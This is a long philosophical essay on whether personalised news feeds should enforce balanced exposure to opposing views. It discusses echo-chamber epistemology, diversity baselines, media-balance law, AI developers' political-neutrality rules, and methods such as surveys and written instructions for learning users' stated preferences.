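Millar (2021), in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity*, goes further and reverses the balanced-exposure norm for scientific issues on which experts clearly agree. Millar argues that laypeople have an obligation to avoid material that contradicts the experts on these issues, although experts may read it, because false claims affect laypeople in ways they can neither prevent nor correct. This contradicts the assumption in Good's theorem that people give each piece of evidence its proper weight. If a misleading article will sway Ana more than it should, she can end up worse off for reading it, even if reading it has no other downside.

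Some bubbles also benefit people for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A support group for Holocaust survivors can exclude deniers to spare its members distress, and its members have no duty to learn the deniers' arguments. This is a good reason to let people shut out abuse, but it does not apply to a survey of shopkeepers.

### What a reliable bubble leaves out

Ranalli and Malcom argue that every echo chamber harms its members, even one that gives them true beliefs. Someone who reads only accurate climate science may never learn why the deniers' arguments fail. That person has reasons to believe the science but lacks what Ranalli and Malcom call "criticism-answering" reasons, which would help the belief survive a challenge. They claim that the person misses something worth having, not that the person's beliefs are unjustified or that anyone has a duty to study denial.

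That modest claim does not require a feed to have a quota, because learning to answer a critic takes time that Ana could spend learning something else. In *There is no fresh air*, Carey and Ventham (2025) doubt that echo chambers are always bad for people. They argue that human beings are finite and fallible, and need to be in many echo chambers just to get things done. But they also say that someone who finds a view unconvincing may not present it as well as a true believer would. If Ana wants to know the shopkeepers' case, the shopkeepers' own survey is a better guide than the cycling group's rebuttal of it.

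Worsnip's *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources* makes a stronger demand, arguing that it is wrong to get news only, or overwhelmingly, from outlets that share one's politics. The argument applies even if those outlets print nothing false. Worsnip accepts that every outlet must select stories by judging what is important, but objects to leaving a story out, or playing it down, because it is inconvenient. For example, left-leaning British papers gave the pound's fall after the Brexit vote much more attention than its later recovery. Worsnip suggests comparing the daily emails of the *Guardian* and *The Times* for two weeks and noting what each leaves out.

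An omission of this kind is harder to deal with than the slant in the voting example. In that example, Ana always receives a verdict, so she knows the outlet has looked at the question, and she can allow for its leaning. If a newspaper ignores the survey, she has nothing to adjust for, and a second paper from the same side may well ignore it too.

Worsnip's obligation to read diverse sources excludes any that a reader is justified in thinking factually unreliable, so it does not require Lackey's reader to press the button. Worsnip answers the complaint that diverse reading takes too long by arguing that the same amount of news is better if it comes from politically varied sources. The voting example is an exception, because a single like-minded verdict helped Ana more than a single balanced or opposing one. Worsnip's answer is more convincing for someone who reads dozens of articles a week,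 since one opposing source might then reveal many omissions.

Regina Rini defends more partisan habits. She argues that people can reasonably put more trust in those who share their values, because they believe those people tend to get moral questions right. Worsnip answers that good judgment about values does not make someone a reliable source of facts. Rini's argument might still support reading one's own side's outlets for their sense of what is important, but Worsnip replies that those outlets will also leave out inconvenient information.

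### Opponents who do not reciprocate

Ana might read the survey and moderate her view while the shopkeepers never open the cyclists' article. Worsnip later examined a version of this problem in which one group becomes less confident on learning that others disagree and another group does not. The political centre then moves towards the second group because of its stubbornness. Worsnip proposed that people should believe what all their evidence supports, including the fact of disagreement, but vote on their "personal take", which is what their own evidence supported before they allowed for the disagreement.

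Joshi (2025), in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, argues that this solution fails when the two sides differ in how they gather evidence. ("Zetetic" means concerned with inquiry.) Once Ana has read the survey, it is part of her own evidence, so her personal take has changed too. She could refuse to read it, read it but vote as if she had not, or watch what the other side reads and vote strategically. Joshi finds none of these fully satisfactory, because they sacrifice rationality, sincerity or fairness. *Striking a Balance* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, starts from a similar conflict between people's duties as believers and as citizens, and proposes thinking of democratic decisions as a joint inquiry.

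Her opponents' refusal to read does not weaken the case that the survey would inform Ana, because it does not make their figures less accurate. The refusal does give her a political reason to hesitate over doing something that would improve her judgment, but that reason matters only if she cares about more than judging correctly.

### When the reader cannot tell a good bubble from a bad one

Most defences of bubbles apply to reliable ones, but people in unreliable bubbles usually think theirs are reliable too. Ranalli and Malcom describe the case of Guinevere Turner, who grew up in an isolated American commune whose leader taught that a UFO would take its members to Venus on 5 January 1974. She believed this and sat up all night with the others, listening for the spacecraft. Everyone she trusted agreed, and she had no access to contrary evidence, so her belief fitted the evidence she had.

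In *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble*, Sheeks (2022) argues that even if some bubbles are good in one sense, all of them are problematic in the sense that bears on whether to stay or try to leave. As Joshi explains the point, a person can be justified in believing that a bubble leads to the truth only by looking at it from outside. Lackey may therefore be right about what makes a bubble good, but this does not help someone inside one decide whether to stay. Fantl's advice has the same weakness, because ignoring counterevidence protects true and false beliefs equally well.

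Levy's and Begby's arguments remain sound, but they would also excuse Turner. They are a good reason not to call her irrational, but they don't justify building a feed that keeps her where she is. A feed's designer chooses what goes into the echo chamber, and Levy thinks the remedy lies there. Millar's rule works better, since a layperson can often find out what most experts think without being able to judge the research. But it covers only scientific questions on which experts clearly agree. Whether to close a high street depends partly on what the residents value, so expert consensus can't settle it.

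Calvert's argument still holds in a weaker form. Suppose Ana thinks there is an even chance that her A-leaning outlet never reports for B. A report for B still lowers her confidence in A to 31%, because only an honest outlet would publish it. A report for A should now raise her confidence from 80% to only 83%, instead of 87%. She can expect to vote correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 80% if she used the balanced outlet.

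A source that only ever reports for one side can mislead Ana if she doesn't suspect that it does so. Worsnip adapts an example from Roger White, in which every economist at a party predicts that interest rates will rise, because the hosts have shot all those who disagreed. A guest who does not know about the shootings has no reason to discount the agreement. If an outlet never reports for B, but Ana thinks it is an honest outlet that leans towards A, five reports for A in a row will make her 98% sure of A, although they are no evidence either way. If an honest A-leaning outlet then reported for B, she would still be 86% sure of A, and would ignore a warning that should have changed her vote.

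She can check, without leaving her bubble, whether the outlet has ever gone against its own side. An honest A-leaning outlet would have only about a 7% chance of backing its own side on all of 20 separate questions like the closure, so an unbroken record should make her suspicious. But an outlet could pass this test by dissenting at random or on trivial matters. The test also cannot reveal stories the outlet never mentioned, so she has to look for those in what others have published.

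Worsnip's case for diverse sources is therefore stronger when people cannot judge their own bubble, because they cannot correct for omissions they do not know about or rule them out, but it does not establish how much opposing material they need. Ana would learn a good deal about her usual paper by comparing daily emails for two weeks, and repeating the comparison from time to time would burden her far less than a permanent quota. A stated-utility feed could offer such a comparison, and Ana would have reason to accept it if she wants to vote for the better policy. If she declines, her stated wishes give the feed no reason to show it to her, although she may be declining only because her present sources have made her too confident.

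## Who decides what counts as balanced

A feed that follows the balanced-exposure norm would show Ana the shopkeepers' survey even if she declined to see it. To build such a feed, somebody has to specify what kind of variety it needs, what proportions count as balanced and how to measure them. People who agree that feeds should be balanced can disagree about each of these choices, which determine what Ana sees.

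### Balanced in what respect, and compared with what

Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023), in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, point out that a feed can vary its viewpoints, sources, topics or formats. Variety in one does not guarantee variety in another. Suppose Ana's feed contained ten articles from ten outlets, five left-leaning and five right-leaning. All ten could still favour the closure, because opinions about a high street need not follow party lines. Choosing authors to match the town's mix of ages would bring in more pensioners, but not necessarily more opponents. Engineers often measure variety by topic, which Helberger, Moeller and Vrijenhoek (2020), in *Diversity by design*, criticise because it does not account for different opinions about the same topic.

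Even a rule that covers only views for and against the closure needs a baseline, meaning the proportions that count as balanced. The figures in the table are invented and show a ten-item feed under four reasonable baselines.

| Baseline | Situation in Ana's town | Items for closure | Items against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | There are two sides | 5 | 5 |
| Public opinion | 40% of residents favour closure | 4 | 6 |
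| Expert opinion | 80% of transport researchers favour closure | 8 | 2 |
| What is published | 30% of local articles favour closure | 3 | 7 |

With no rule, Ana's feed had four items on her side and one against, so it already met the expert baseline. Under the last baseline, most of the items would be against her side.

Each baseline also depends on other choices. To give each side an equal share, somebody has to decide how many sides there are. If a residents' group proposes closing the street only at weekends, and the feed treats this as a third position, full closure drops from five items to about three even though nobody has changed their mind. A public-opinion baseline gives new proposals almost no space, since few people support an idea they have not heard of. An expert baseline depends on who counts as an expert, and economists who study retail might like the closure less than transport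 researchers do. A baseline of what is published favours whoever publishes most, such as a motoring group that can afford a press office.

Giving opposing claims similar weight can also mislead readers about facts when the evidence for them is very unequal, a problem known as false balance. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied climate reporting in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. They found that about half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it, although climate scientists were not nearly so evenly divided.

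Suppose there are ten sound studies of whether closures like the one in Ana's town reduce shops' trade, and nine found no loss. A feed that showed her one study on each side would suggest that researchers are evenly split. But the vote also depends on what residents value, and there a better baseline is the split of opinion among residents, or equal space for each side. A careful rule would therefore have to sort items by the question they address before balancing them, and campaigners would argue over the sorting.

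### Measures that choose a baseline by themselves

A common measure of variety is intra-list diversity, the average difference between all pairs of items on a list. Suppose two items count as different (1) if they take opposite sides on the closure and as alike (0) if they take the same side. A list of ten items has 45 pairs, so if *a* items favour closure,

D = a(10 − a) / 45

The equal-shares feed scores 0.56, the public-opinion feed 0.53, the feed based on what is published 0.47 and the expert feed 0.36. The measure is highest at equal shares, whatever the issue, so a platform that tries to maximise it has chosen equal shares as its baseline, perhaps without anyone discussing that choice.

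A measure could instead grade how far apart two items are on a scale of opinion, but the highest-scoring list would then take half its items from each extreme. Ana would read five people who want to ban all cars from the town and five who want to ban bicycles, and nobody in between.

Results also depend on whether the measure covers one person or everybody. Bengani and colleagues report that when Spotify personalised its podcast recommendations, the podcasts each listener streamed became 11.5% less diverse, while the range streamed by all listeners together grew by almost 6%. They also describe an audit of Apple News in which three outlets supplied over 45% of the stories in a section where software made the selection, compared with 24% in one where editors did. The audit does not establish whether 24% is the right figure.

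Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018), in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, argue that anyone setting a benchmark for diversity must first say what the diversity is for. They describe three aims, each based on a different view of democracy. If the aim is individual choice, the test is whether Ana is satisfied and knows what else she could read. If the aim is public debate, the test is whether people engage with views they oppose. If the aim is to challenge powerful interests, the feed should abandon neutrality and favour marginal voices, such as residents of an outlying estate whom both campaigns have ignored.

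People can want more diverse feeds without wanting balanced ones. Helberger and colleagues suggest different aims for different services. They expect commercial feeds to serve individual choice and, to some extent, public debate, and suggest that public-service media could give space to marginal voices. Ranking items by what users say they value, with alternatives clearly marked, would serve individual choice without any quota, while a feed built to challenge powerful interests would be deliberately unbalanced.

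### Choosing for adults who did not ask

Opponents of a balance rule can object that it is paternalistic, since it overrides an adult's wishes for her own good. They can also object that it is not neutral, since whoever picks the baseline has political opinions and could favour one side. A rule meant to benefit Ana's neighbours would avoid the first objection, but somebody would still have to decide whether Ana sees two opposing items or five. If Ana chose the baseline herself, neither objection would apply.

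Such worries have influenced policy. In 2013 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, considered whether media policy should try to make people consume more diverse views. According to Helberger and colleagues, it concluded that policymakers should consider what people consume but intervene only in what is supplied.

Helberger and colleagues think that a feed can nudge people towards diversity without violating their autonomy. They use a scheme by Hansen and Jespersen, which separates visible nudges from hidden ones, and nudges that prompt reflection from those that work through habit. A panel showing Ana that 90% of her reading last month favoured the closure is visible and prompts reflection, so they see little wrong with it. Openly adding opposing sources to her default settings relies more on habit, so they suggest safeguards, such as letting her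 reset the default, choose another ranking method or complain. They reject secretly swapping items in her feed, even to increase diversity, because people would then hold Ana responsible for choices she would not otherwise have made.

This is a good defence of a balanced default, but it does not support the full balanced-exposure norm, which applies whether or not people ask for variety. If Ana can reset the default, she can remove the survey. The default still matters a great deal because many people never change their settings, so whoever picks it in effect picks the balance for them.

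*Epistemic Paternalism and Social Media*, a chapter of *Algorithms and Autonomy*, defends paternalism more directly. It defines epistemic paternalism as acting regardless of what someone might wish, purely because it might improve their knowledge or understanding. An improvement must concern a question that interests the person, and must leave them better off in at least one such respect and worse off in none.

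The chapter's main example is Click-Gap, a ranking signal that Facebook introduced in 2019. It demoted websites that got a disproportionate share of their visitors from Facebook, on the theory that such sites were succeeding by exploiting the feed. Facebook did not let users switch it off, but the chapter argues that it still respected their autonomy, because a belief is a person's own if they would endorse it on reflection, and most people want their beliefs to be accurate and justified. On this view, demoting a junk site that would have misled someone about vaccines takes away nothing they would want on reflection.

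This argument is convincing for junk sites, but it does not transfer easily to a quota of opposing views, because a quota has to take account of what each item argues and Click-Gap did not. The chapter's definition of an improvement is also hard to apply here. The survey takes another item's place, so Ana may miss something that item would have taught her about the closure. She would then be better informed in one respect and worse informed in another.

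The chapter's other proposals avoid this drawback. One would add a link to opposing arguments in the menu of a one-sided forum on Reddit, a site of discussion boards. Members could follow the link or ignore it, and anyone who changed their mind would do so after weighing reasons. The chapter concedes that many members would never click. Another proposal would limit moderators' power to ban people for who they are or for disagreeing. This would let dissenters into a forum without dictating how many of their views anyone must read.

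### Whether a stated-utility feed is neutral

Supporters of balance can reply that every ranking favours something, so a stated-utility feed also imposes a choice on its users. They are right that such a feed is not neutral. Ana asked for careful writing and no shouting, and a designer had to decide how software would recognise both. If the software learned to recognise careful writing from magazine essays, it might rate the cyclists' polished article above the shopkeepers' plain survey. The designer would then have made Ana's feed favour closure without thinking about the high street. The designer also decides which questions to ask users and which posts enter the pool.

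But unlike a quota, these choices don't require anyone to decide how many sides the closure debate has or how much space each deserves. A stated-utility feed can use the same procedure for Ana and for Ben, who opposes the closure. Ana can also correct the feed by saying that she didn't mean to exclude plain writing. Outsiders can test it for a political tilt by giving it pairs of equally good articles, one for the closure and one against, and checking whether it treats them alike.

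The reply is stronger for people who have stated no preferences. A feed has to show them something, and "whatever you value" is no guide until they say what they value. Equal shares, expert opinion or the newest posts would all be choices made on their behalf. Someone who thinks Ana's stated wishes should override a balance rule can therefore still accept a balanced default for a neighbour who has never opened the settings.

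### What the law has required

The most famous balance rule was the fairness doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out for American broadcasters in 1949. It required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. Stations did not have to give each side equal time, and they could choose the speakers and formats. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969, relying on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies. The FCC abandoned it in 1987 after concluding that it discouraged stations from covering controversial issues. Earlier that year, Congress had voted to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill.

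The doctrine governed what a station broadcast over time, but listeners could still choose to hear only the programmes they agreed with. A personalised feed selects what one particular person sees, though she can still scroll past it. A similar rule for feeds would therefore affect what people read more than the doctrine affected what they heard. Such a rule would probably fail in American courts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority reasoned that a state may not interfere with a platform's selection of posts to make it more ideologically balanced. The majority did not decide how the law should treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

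British broadcasters must report news with due impartiality. Ofcom, the regulator, takes "due" to mean appropriate to the subject, so a programme need not give every view equal time. Editors can therefore avoid false balance, but they have to judge each case, and they cannot do that for every item a recommender ranks for millions of people.

Many European public broadcasters must offer a range of views within their own programmes, a duty called internal pluralism. In *Merely Facilitating or Actively Stimulating Diverse Media Choices?*, Helberger (2015) considers whether they should also use recommenders to steer audiences towards that range. Some people have proposed a publicly funded search engine for this purpose, but Helberger objects that there is no measurable benchmark of sufficient diversity to hold it to. Helberger would treat diverse recommendations as an extension of editorial work.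 European countries can also require on-screen programme guides to display public-service channels prominently, but this favours certain sources rather than balancing opinions.

The EU's newer rules mostly give people control. The Digital Services Act lets users choose a feed without profiling (using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests), but that feed could easily be one-sided. If Ana switched to the newest posts from accounts she follows, she would mostly see cyclists. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires member states to ensure that public-service media impartially offer a range of information and opinions. It also gives audiences the right, from May 2027, to rearrange the menus they use to reach television and radio services.

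| Rule | Does it require balance? | Does it give users control? |
|---|---|---|
| US fairness doctrine, 1949–1987 | Yes, across a station's output | No |
| British due impartiality | Yes, as appropriate to the subject | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | Yes, through a feed without profiling |
| European Media Freedom Act | Only from public-service media | Yes, over television and radio menus |

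None of these rules requires a social network to show a particular person a balanced set of opinions.

### What AI developers promise

People also get political information from chatbots, and some developers publish rules or tests for how their models should handle it. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a test built from pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite political sides. Its main score depends on whether the model helps both sides equally well. A model could score well on this measure by writing Ana a strong case for the closure and Ben an equally strong case against it, so it can treat users equally without giving each of them a balanced answer. The test separately checks whether answers acknowledge opposing views.

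OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the Model Spec as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2026 version, a model should approach questions objectively unless somebody asks it to take a side. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the request must be explicit, not inferred from what the model thinks the user wants to hear. If Ana asks for the best case for closing the high street, the model should give it. If she asks only whether the street should close, the model should not argue for closure just because it remembers that she cycles.

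This rule gives much more weight to stated preferences than to inferred ones, but OpenAI does not treat all its defaults this way. OpenAI (2025) said in the April 2025 version of the Spec that it preferred to let context override as many instructions as possible, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, confirms that the new version keeps these weaker defaults alongside ones that users must override explicitly. A model may therefore pick up a user's taste in style from context but should not pick up their politics that way.

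The 2026 version also addresses considered preferences. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and says the model should raise relevant information and help the user reflect. A chatbot could thus tell Ana that the cyclists' sales figures come from a city with far better buses, and ask whether she wants to see the shopkeepers' survey. It should not treat its prediction of her answer as her decision. This approach is more cautious than Vendrov and Nixon's proposal to serve a user's extrapolated volition, in which the software would act on such a prediction.

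Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Even if they did, readers would not always choose the slant themselves, because the companies and groups that build products on OpenAI's models can also ask for a particular perspective. The cycling group could set up a chatbot that argues for the closure, and a resident who used it without knowing who built it would get a one-sided answer they hadn't asked for.

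## How a feed could learn what a person values, and who would run it

A stated-utility feed needs a score for every post it might show Ana, but she will rate a few of them at most. X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts each time she opens it. The feed's operator therefore has to estimate the scores from evidence about her, and each kind of evidence tends to produce different errors.

| Method | Input | Computation | Main cost | Typical error |
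|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Clicks, replies, viewing time | Predict each action, then add up the predictions with weights | Very little, since people produce the data by using the feed | Counts impulse and annoyance as value |
| Item survey | An answer to a question about one post | Rank posts by the answers | Interrupts people and covers few posts | Small changes in wording change the answers |
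| Predicted survey answer | A sample of answers, plus behaviour | Train a model to guess the missing answers | Large surveys in many places | The guesses are weak |
| Later endorsement | A rating given days or weeks afterwards | Learn which kinds of feed earn good ratings | Slow, and few people reply | Nobody knows which post earned the rating |
| Instructions | A description in ordinary language | A language model compares each post with the description | Computing, and the effort of writing | The description leaves things out |

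### Why more engagement can mean less value

Users' behaviour can mislead even an operator who wants only to make them happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show this with a mathematical model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the operator to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping somebody will move the bowl out of reach.

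In the model, each person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes straight on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

- *p* is the probability that a post appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call moreishness.
- *q* is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still wants another.
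- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of whatever the person could have done instead.

A visit has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self may then keep the person there for another p/(1 − p) posts, which bring the reflective self nothing and cost it W each. The expected number of posts, T, and the expected value of the visit, S, are therefore

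T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The person stays away if S would be negative. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8 for Ana, so on reflection she would like to read about five posts an evening.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts read | Value of the visit to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 83% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

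An operator who could see only how much she read would keep making the feed more moreish until she reached ten posts, at which point her visits would be worth nothing to her. If the feed became slightly more moreish than that, she would quit without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever moreishness is the only thing the operator can change.

A visit can also be longer because the posts are better. If better posts raised *q* to 0.875 and none of them were moreish, Ana would read eight posts and the visit would be worth 8 to her. She also reads eight posts in the third row of the table, where the visit is worth 2, so the operator cannot tell from the length of her visits which of these feeds it is running. Some moreishness may even benefit Ana. If the more tempting posts were also better, so that *v* rose by 0.8 × *p*, the best feed for her would have a moreishness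 of 50%, and a visit of six posts would be worth 6 to her. Above 50%, she would gain less from each visit even though she read more posts, and at 13 or 14 posts she would again gain nothing.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are what the person actually wants. Whether getting what either self wants would make Ana's life go better is a separate question.

Ana could try to train the feed by refusing tempting posts so that the algorithm learns to offer something else. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who does this. Each time she refuses a post, she misses whatever she would have got from it. Suppose she spends ten minutes on each council video she watches and four minutes on each article. A feed that maximises viewing time will favour the articles only once she has refused more than six in ten of the videos.

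Some kinds of behaviour reveal a person's values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and had a language model label the values expressed in posts in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But when selecting among those posts, X's algorithm tended to promote the values that users ranked lower (−0.15). This mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, for whom it vanished in a repeat of the study.

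Replies may explain part of this. People liked and reposted posts that expressed values close to their own, but the posts they replied to matched their values barely or not at all, and X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation with an experiment, but it fits Ana's case, since her replies to council rows put those rows at the top of her feed. An operator that could use only behaviour would probably learn more about her values from whom she follows and what she reposts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's policy brief *Long-Term User Value* (2025) accepts the accounts people follow as a sign of lasting preference where they have stated none. Likes need more careful interpretation. The programmer Adam Wiggins, who trained a personal feed on past likes, realised that many of them had been social gestures.

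### What people pick when somebody asks

The obvious alternative is to ask people about the posts themselves. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets in Twitter's engagement ranking for each user, along with the ten latest from accounts the user followed. Users then saw them all in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

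The tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking picked were angrier than the latest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the tweets varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, both by 0.24, and they left users feeling worse about the other side. Users wanted the ranking's picks very slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted its political picks less (−0.18). Twitter had found in its own tests that the ranking kept people on the site for longer, so on politics it was following users' behaviour rather than their stated preferences.

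Milli and colleagues then built a small stated-preference feed. They scored each of a user's 20 or so tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", kept the ten with the highest scores, and broke ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's selection. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's opponents, and nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ana, for example, would no longer see a shopkeeper insulting cyclists, but she would still see a cyclist insulting shopkeepers. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the stated-preference feed also made no significant difference to how users felt about either side.

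This counts against the hope that reflection will make people less partisan. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and her co-authors suggest that a preference for one's own political side, by contrast, may be partly deliberate. In the two-selves model, Ana's reflective self may be as partisan as her impulsive one.

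Their pool was small, and engagement ranking had chosen about half of it, so it may have held few civil tweets from the other side for anyone to approve. They also tried a variant that broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random. Ties were common because there were only three possible answers, and this variant cut hostility sharply without showing people more tweets from their own side. The user loses nothing under such a rule by the feed's own measure, because it only decides between posts the user rated equally.

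Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, reached a more hopeful result with a different method. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. Each person then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar material they wanted in an ideal feed. People gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but had engaged no more with them than with unreliable ones. The final sample was only 20 people and excluded four whose behaviour matched their coins, so the study cannot show how common it is for people's behaviour to differ from what they say they want.

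The 20 interviewees arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for an imagined user, who was a liberal activist, an undecided teenager or a young conservative. They mostly discussed balance and trustworthiness. Eleven mentioned accuracy or trustworthy sources, and five mentioned entertainment. Their feeds put more reliable sources at the top than a ranking by total engagement did, and mixed left-wing and right-wing posts about as much as that ranking. Kim and colleagues conclude that ranking by stated preferences need not lead to echo chambers.

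That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The researchers had picked the 15 posts to span the political spectrum, so some mixture was likely whatever people did. More importantly, people were deciding what somebody else ought to see. The researchers wanted judgments about how feeds should work in general, and used imagined users to discourage people from describing themselves flatteringly. But someone can sincerely recommend balance for a stranger without wanting much of it in their own feed.

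The two studies also differed in that Milli's users judged tweets one at a time, while Kim's participants composed a whole list. Ana might truthfully say that she wants a feed covering both sides of the closure, then turn down every opposing post because no single one seems worth her time. Questions about single posts alone would never reveal that she wants both sides covered. Whoever writes the questions therefore has some influence over how one-sided her feed becomes, even if every answer is her own.

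### Predicting the answers nobody gave

A platform can't ask users about every post, so it surveys a sample and trains a model to predict the remaining answers. The best public account of how well this works is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which records what 18 specialists told one another at a workshop. Five of the seven platforms represented there already ran such surveys, and several platforms had built models to predict the answers. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's real answers.

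A correlation of 0.2 is weak. If predictions and answers both follow a normal distribution, the user would agree with the model about 56% of the time when it ranks one post above another. A feed that picked posts by these predictions would capture a fifth of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the user's answers would bring. That may still be worthwhile with 1,700 candidates to choose from, but many of the top posts would be ranked there by mistake.

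The wording of a survey question also matters, because people answer "Do you like this post?" quite differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Ana might well say no to the first about the shopkeepers' survey and yes to the second, so choosing between the questions partly means choosing whether to serve her or her neighbours. Operators sometimes pick a question for the answers they expect it to produce. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change, and that former Facebook employees have claimed the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

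Meta has published an unusually detailed test of survey-based ranking. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked people straight after a video how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and trained a model to predict, for any user and any video, whether the answer would be favourable. The ranking system raised a video's score if the predicted probability was above 0.76, lowered it if the probability was below 0.38, and otherwise left it unchanged.

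In a 14-day trial, the change raised sessions per user by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large, and reduced presses of "not interested" by 2.6%. Likes went up slightly and reports of bad content went down. These gains are small, though on a very large platform they affect many people. They suggest that asking users a direct question can improve a feed without reducing how much they use it.

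The question, however, is about coming back, which is what the operator wants. The researchers compared it with a more familiar question, whether the video was worth the viewer's time. Adding answers about returning to a model that predicted whether people would use the platform the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%, while adding answers about whether the video was worth their time did not improve it. A company that selects survey questions by how well they predict return visits would therefore keep the question about returning and discard the one about time, although the latter is closer to what a stated-utility feed needs. In Kleinberg's model, people return whenever a visit is worth more to them than nothing, so an operator cannot tell from return visits whether a feed is excellent or barely worth opening. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results do not establish value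 to users over a longer period.

A longer-term test was under way and may still be. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023), a WIRED article, described a project with Meta employees and several universities to change Facebook's ranking for volunteers in response to their feedback over several months. The team does not appear to have published any results.

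### Asking again later

Forethought's sketch of a better feed relies on ratings that users give weeks after seeing an item, when they are no longer reacting in the moment. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends a more modest use of later judgments, with outside surveys of regret to check whether a platform is serving its users' long-term preferences.

Such ratings are better for checking a feed as a whole than for scoring individual posts. If Ana says she regrets a month of reading, she is judging perhaps a thousand posts at once, and the operator can't tell from that which ones she regrets. It could vary her feed at random each evening and compare her ratings, but 30 evenings provide too little data, so it would have to pool her answers with those of similar people and go back to guessing about her.

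Ratings of a whole service also barely move when the ranking changes. According to Cunningham's workshop, even large ranking changes usually shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Reliably detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations takes more than 6,000 people in each arm of an experiment, and smaller shifts take far more, so only the biggest platforms can learn this way. Memory adds errors too, since Ana may remember the row that made her laugh and forget the article that taught her how buses are funded.

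### Describing a feed in words

Language models allow a feed to use what people write about their preferences instead of inferring them. *Bonsai*, the system that builds feeds from written preferences, runs on the social network Bluesky. Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* gives the example that a user might ask for funny posts about dogs and news of Arsenal football club, with nothing distressing or political.

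An instruction like that still leaves somebody to decide whether an Arsenal player's broken leg is distressing, and whether a row over the club's ownership is political. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this difficulty is the main reason custom feeds have not spread. People think they know what they want, but they describe the ideal case and fail to foresee the awkward ones. The researchers tested a remedy in which a language model interviews the user about what the feed is for, which topics belong in it and what makes a post on those topics welcome or unwelcome.

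All 400 people in the study first described a feed on their own. Some were then interviewed, while the others received similar guidance but revised their descriptions without an interviewer. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview to the one from their first attempt, but 29% preferred the first one and 23% had no preference. In the other group, opinion split almost evenly, so the improvement seems to have come from the interview questions rather than from having a second try.

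An interviewer would be useful to Ana because it could ask whether "careful writing" includes a plainly written survey, or whether she wants to hear from cyclists who oppose the closure. Like anyone who writes questions, it would also influence her answers. She may not think to ask for opposing views unless it mentions them, and if it does, she may agree out of politeness.

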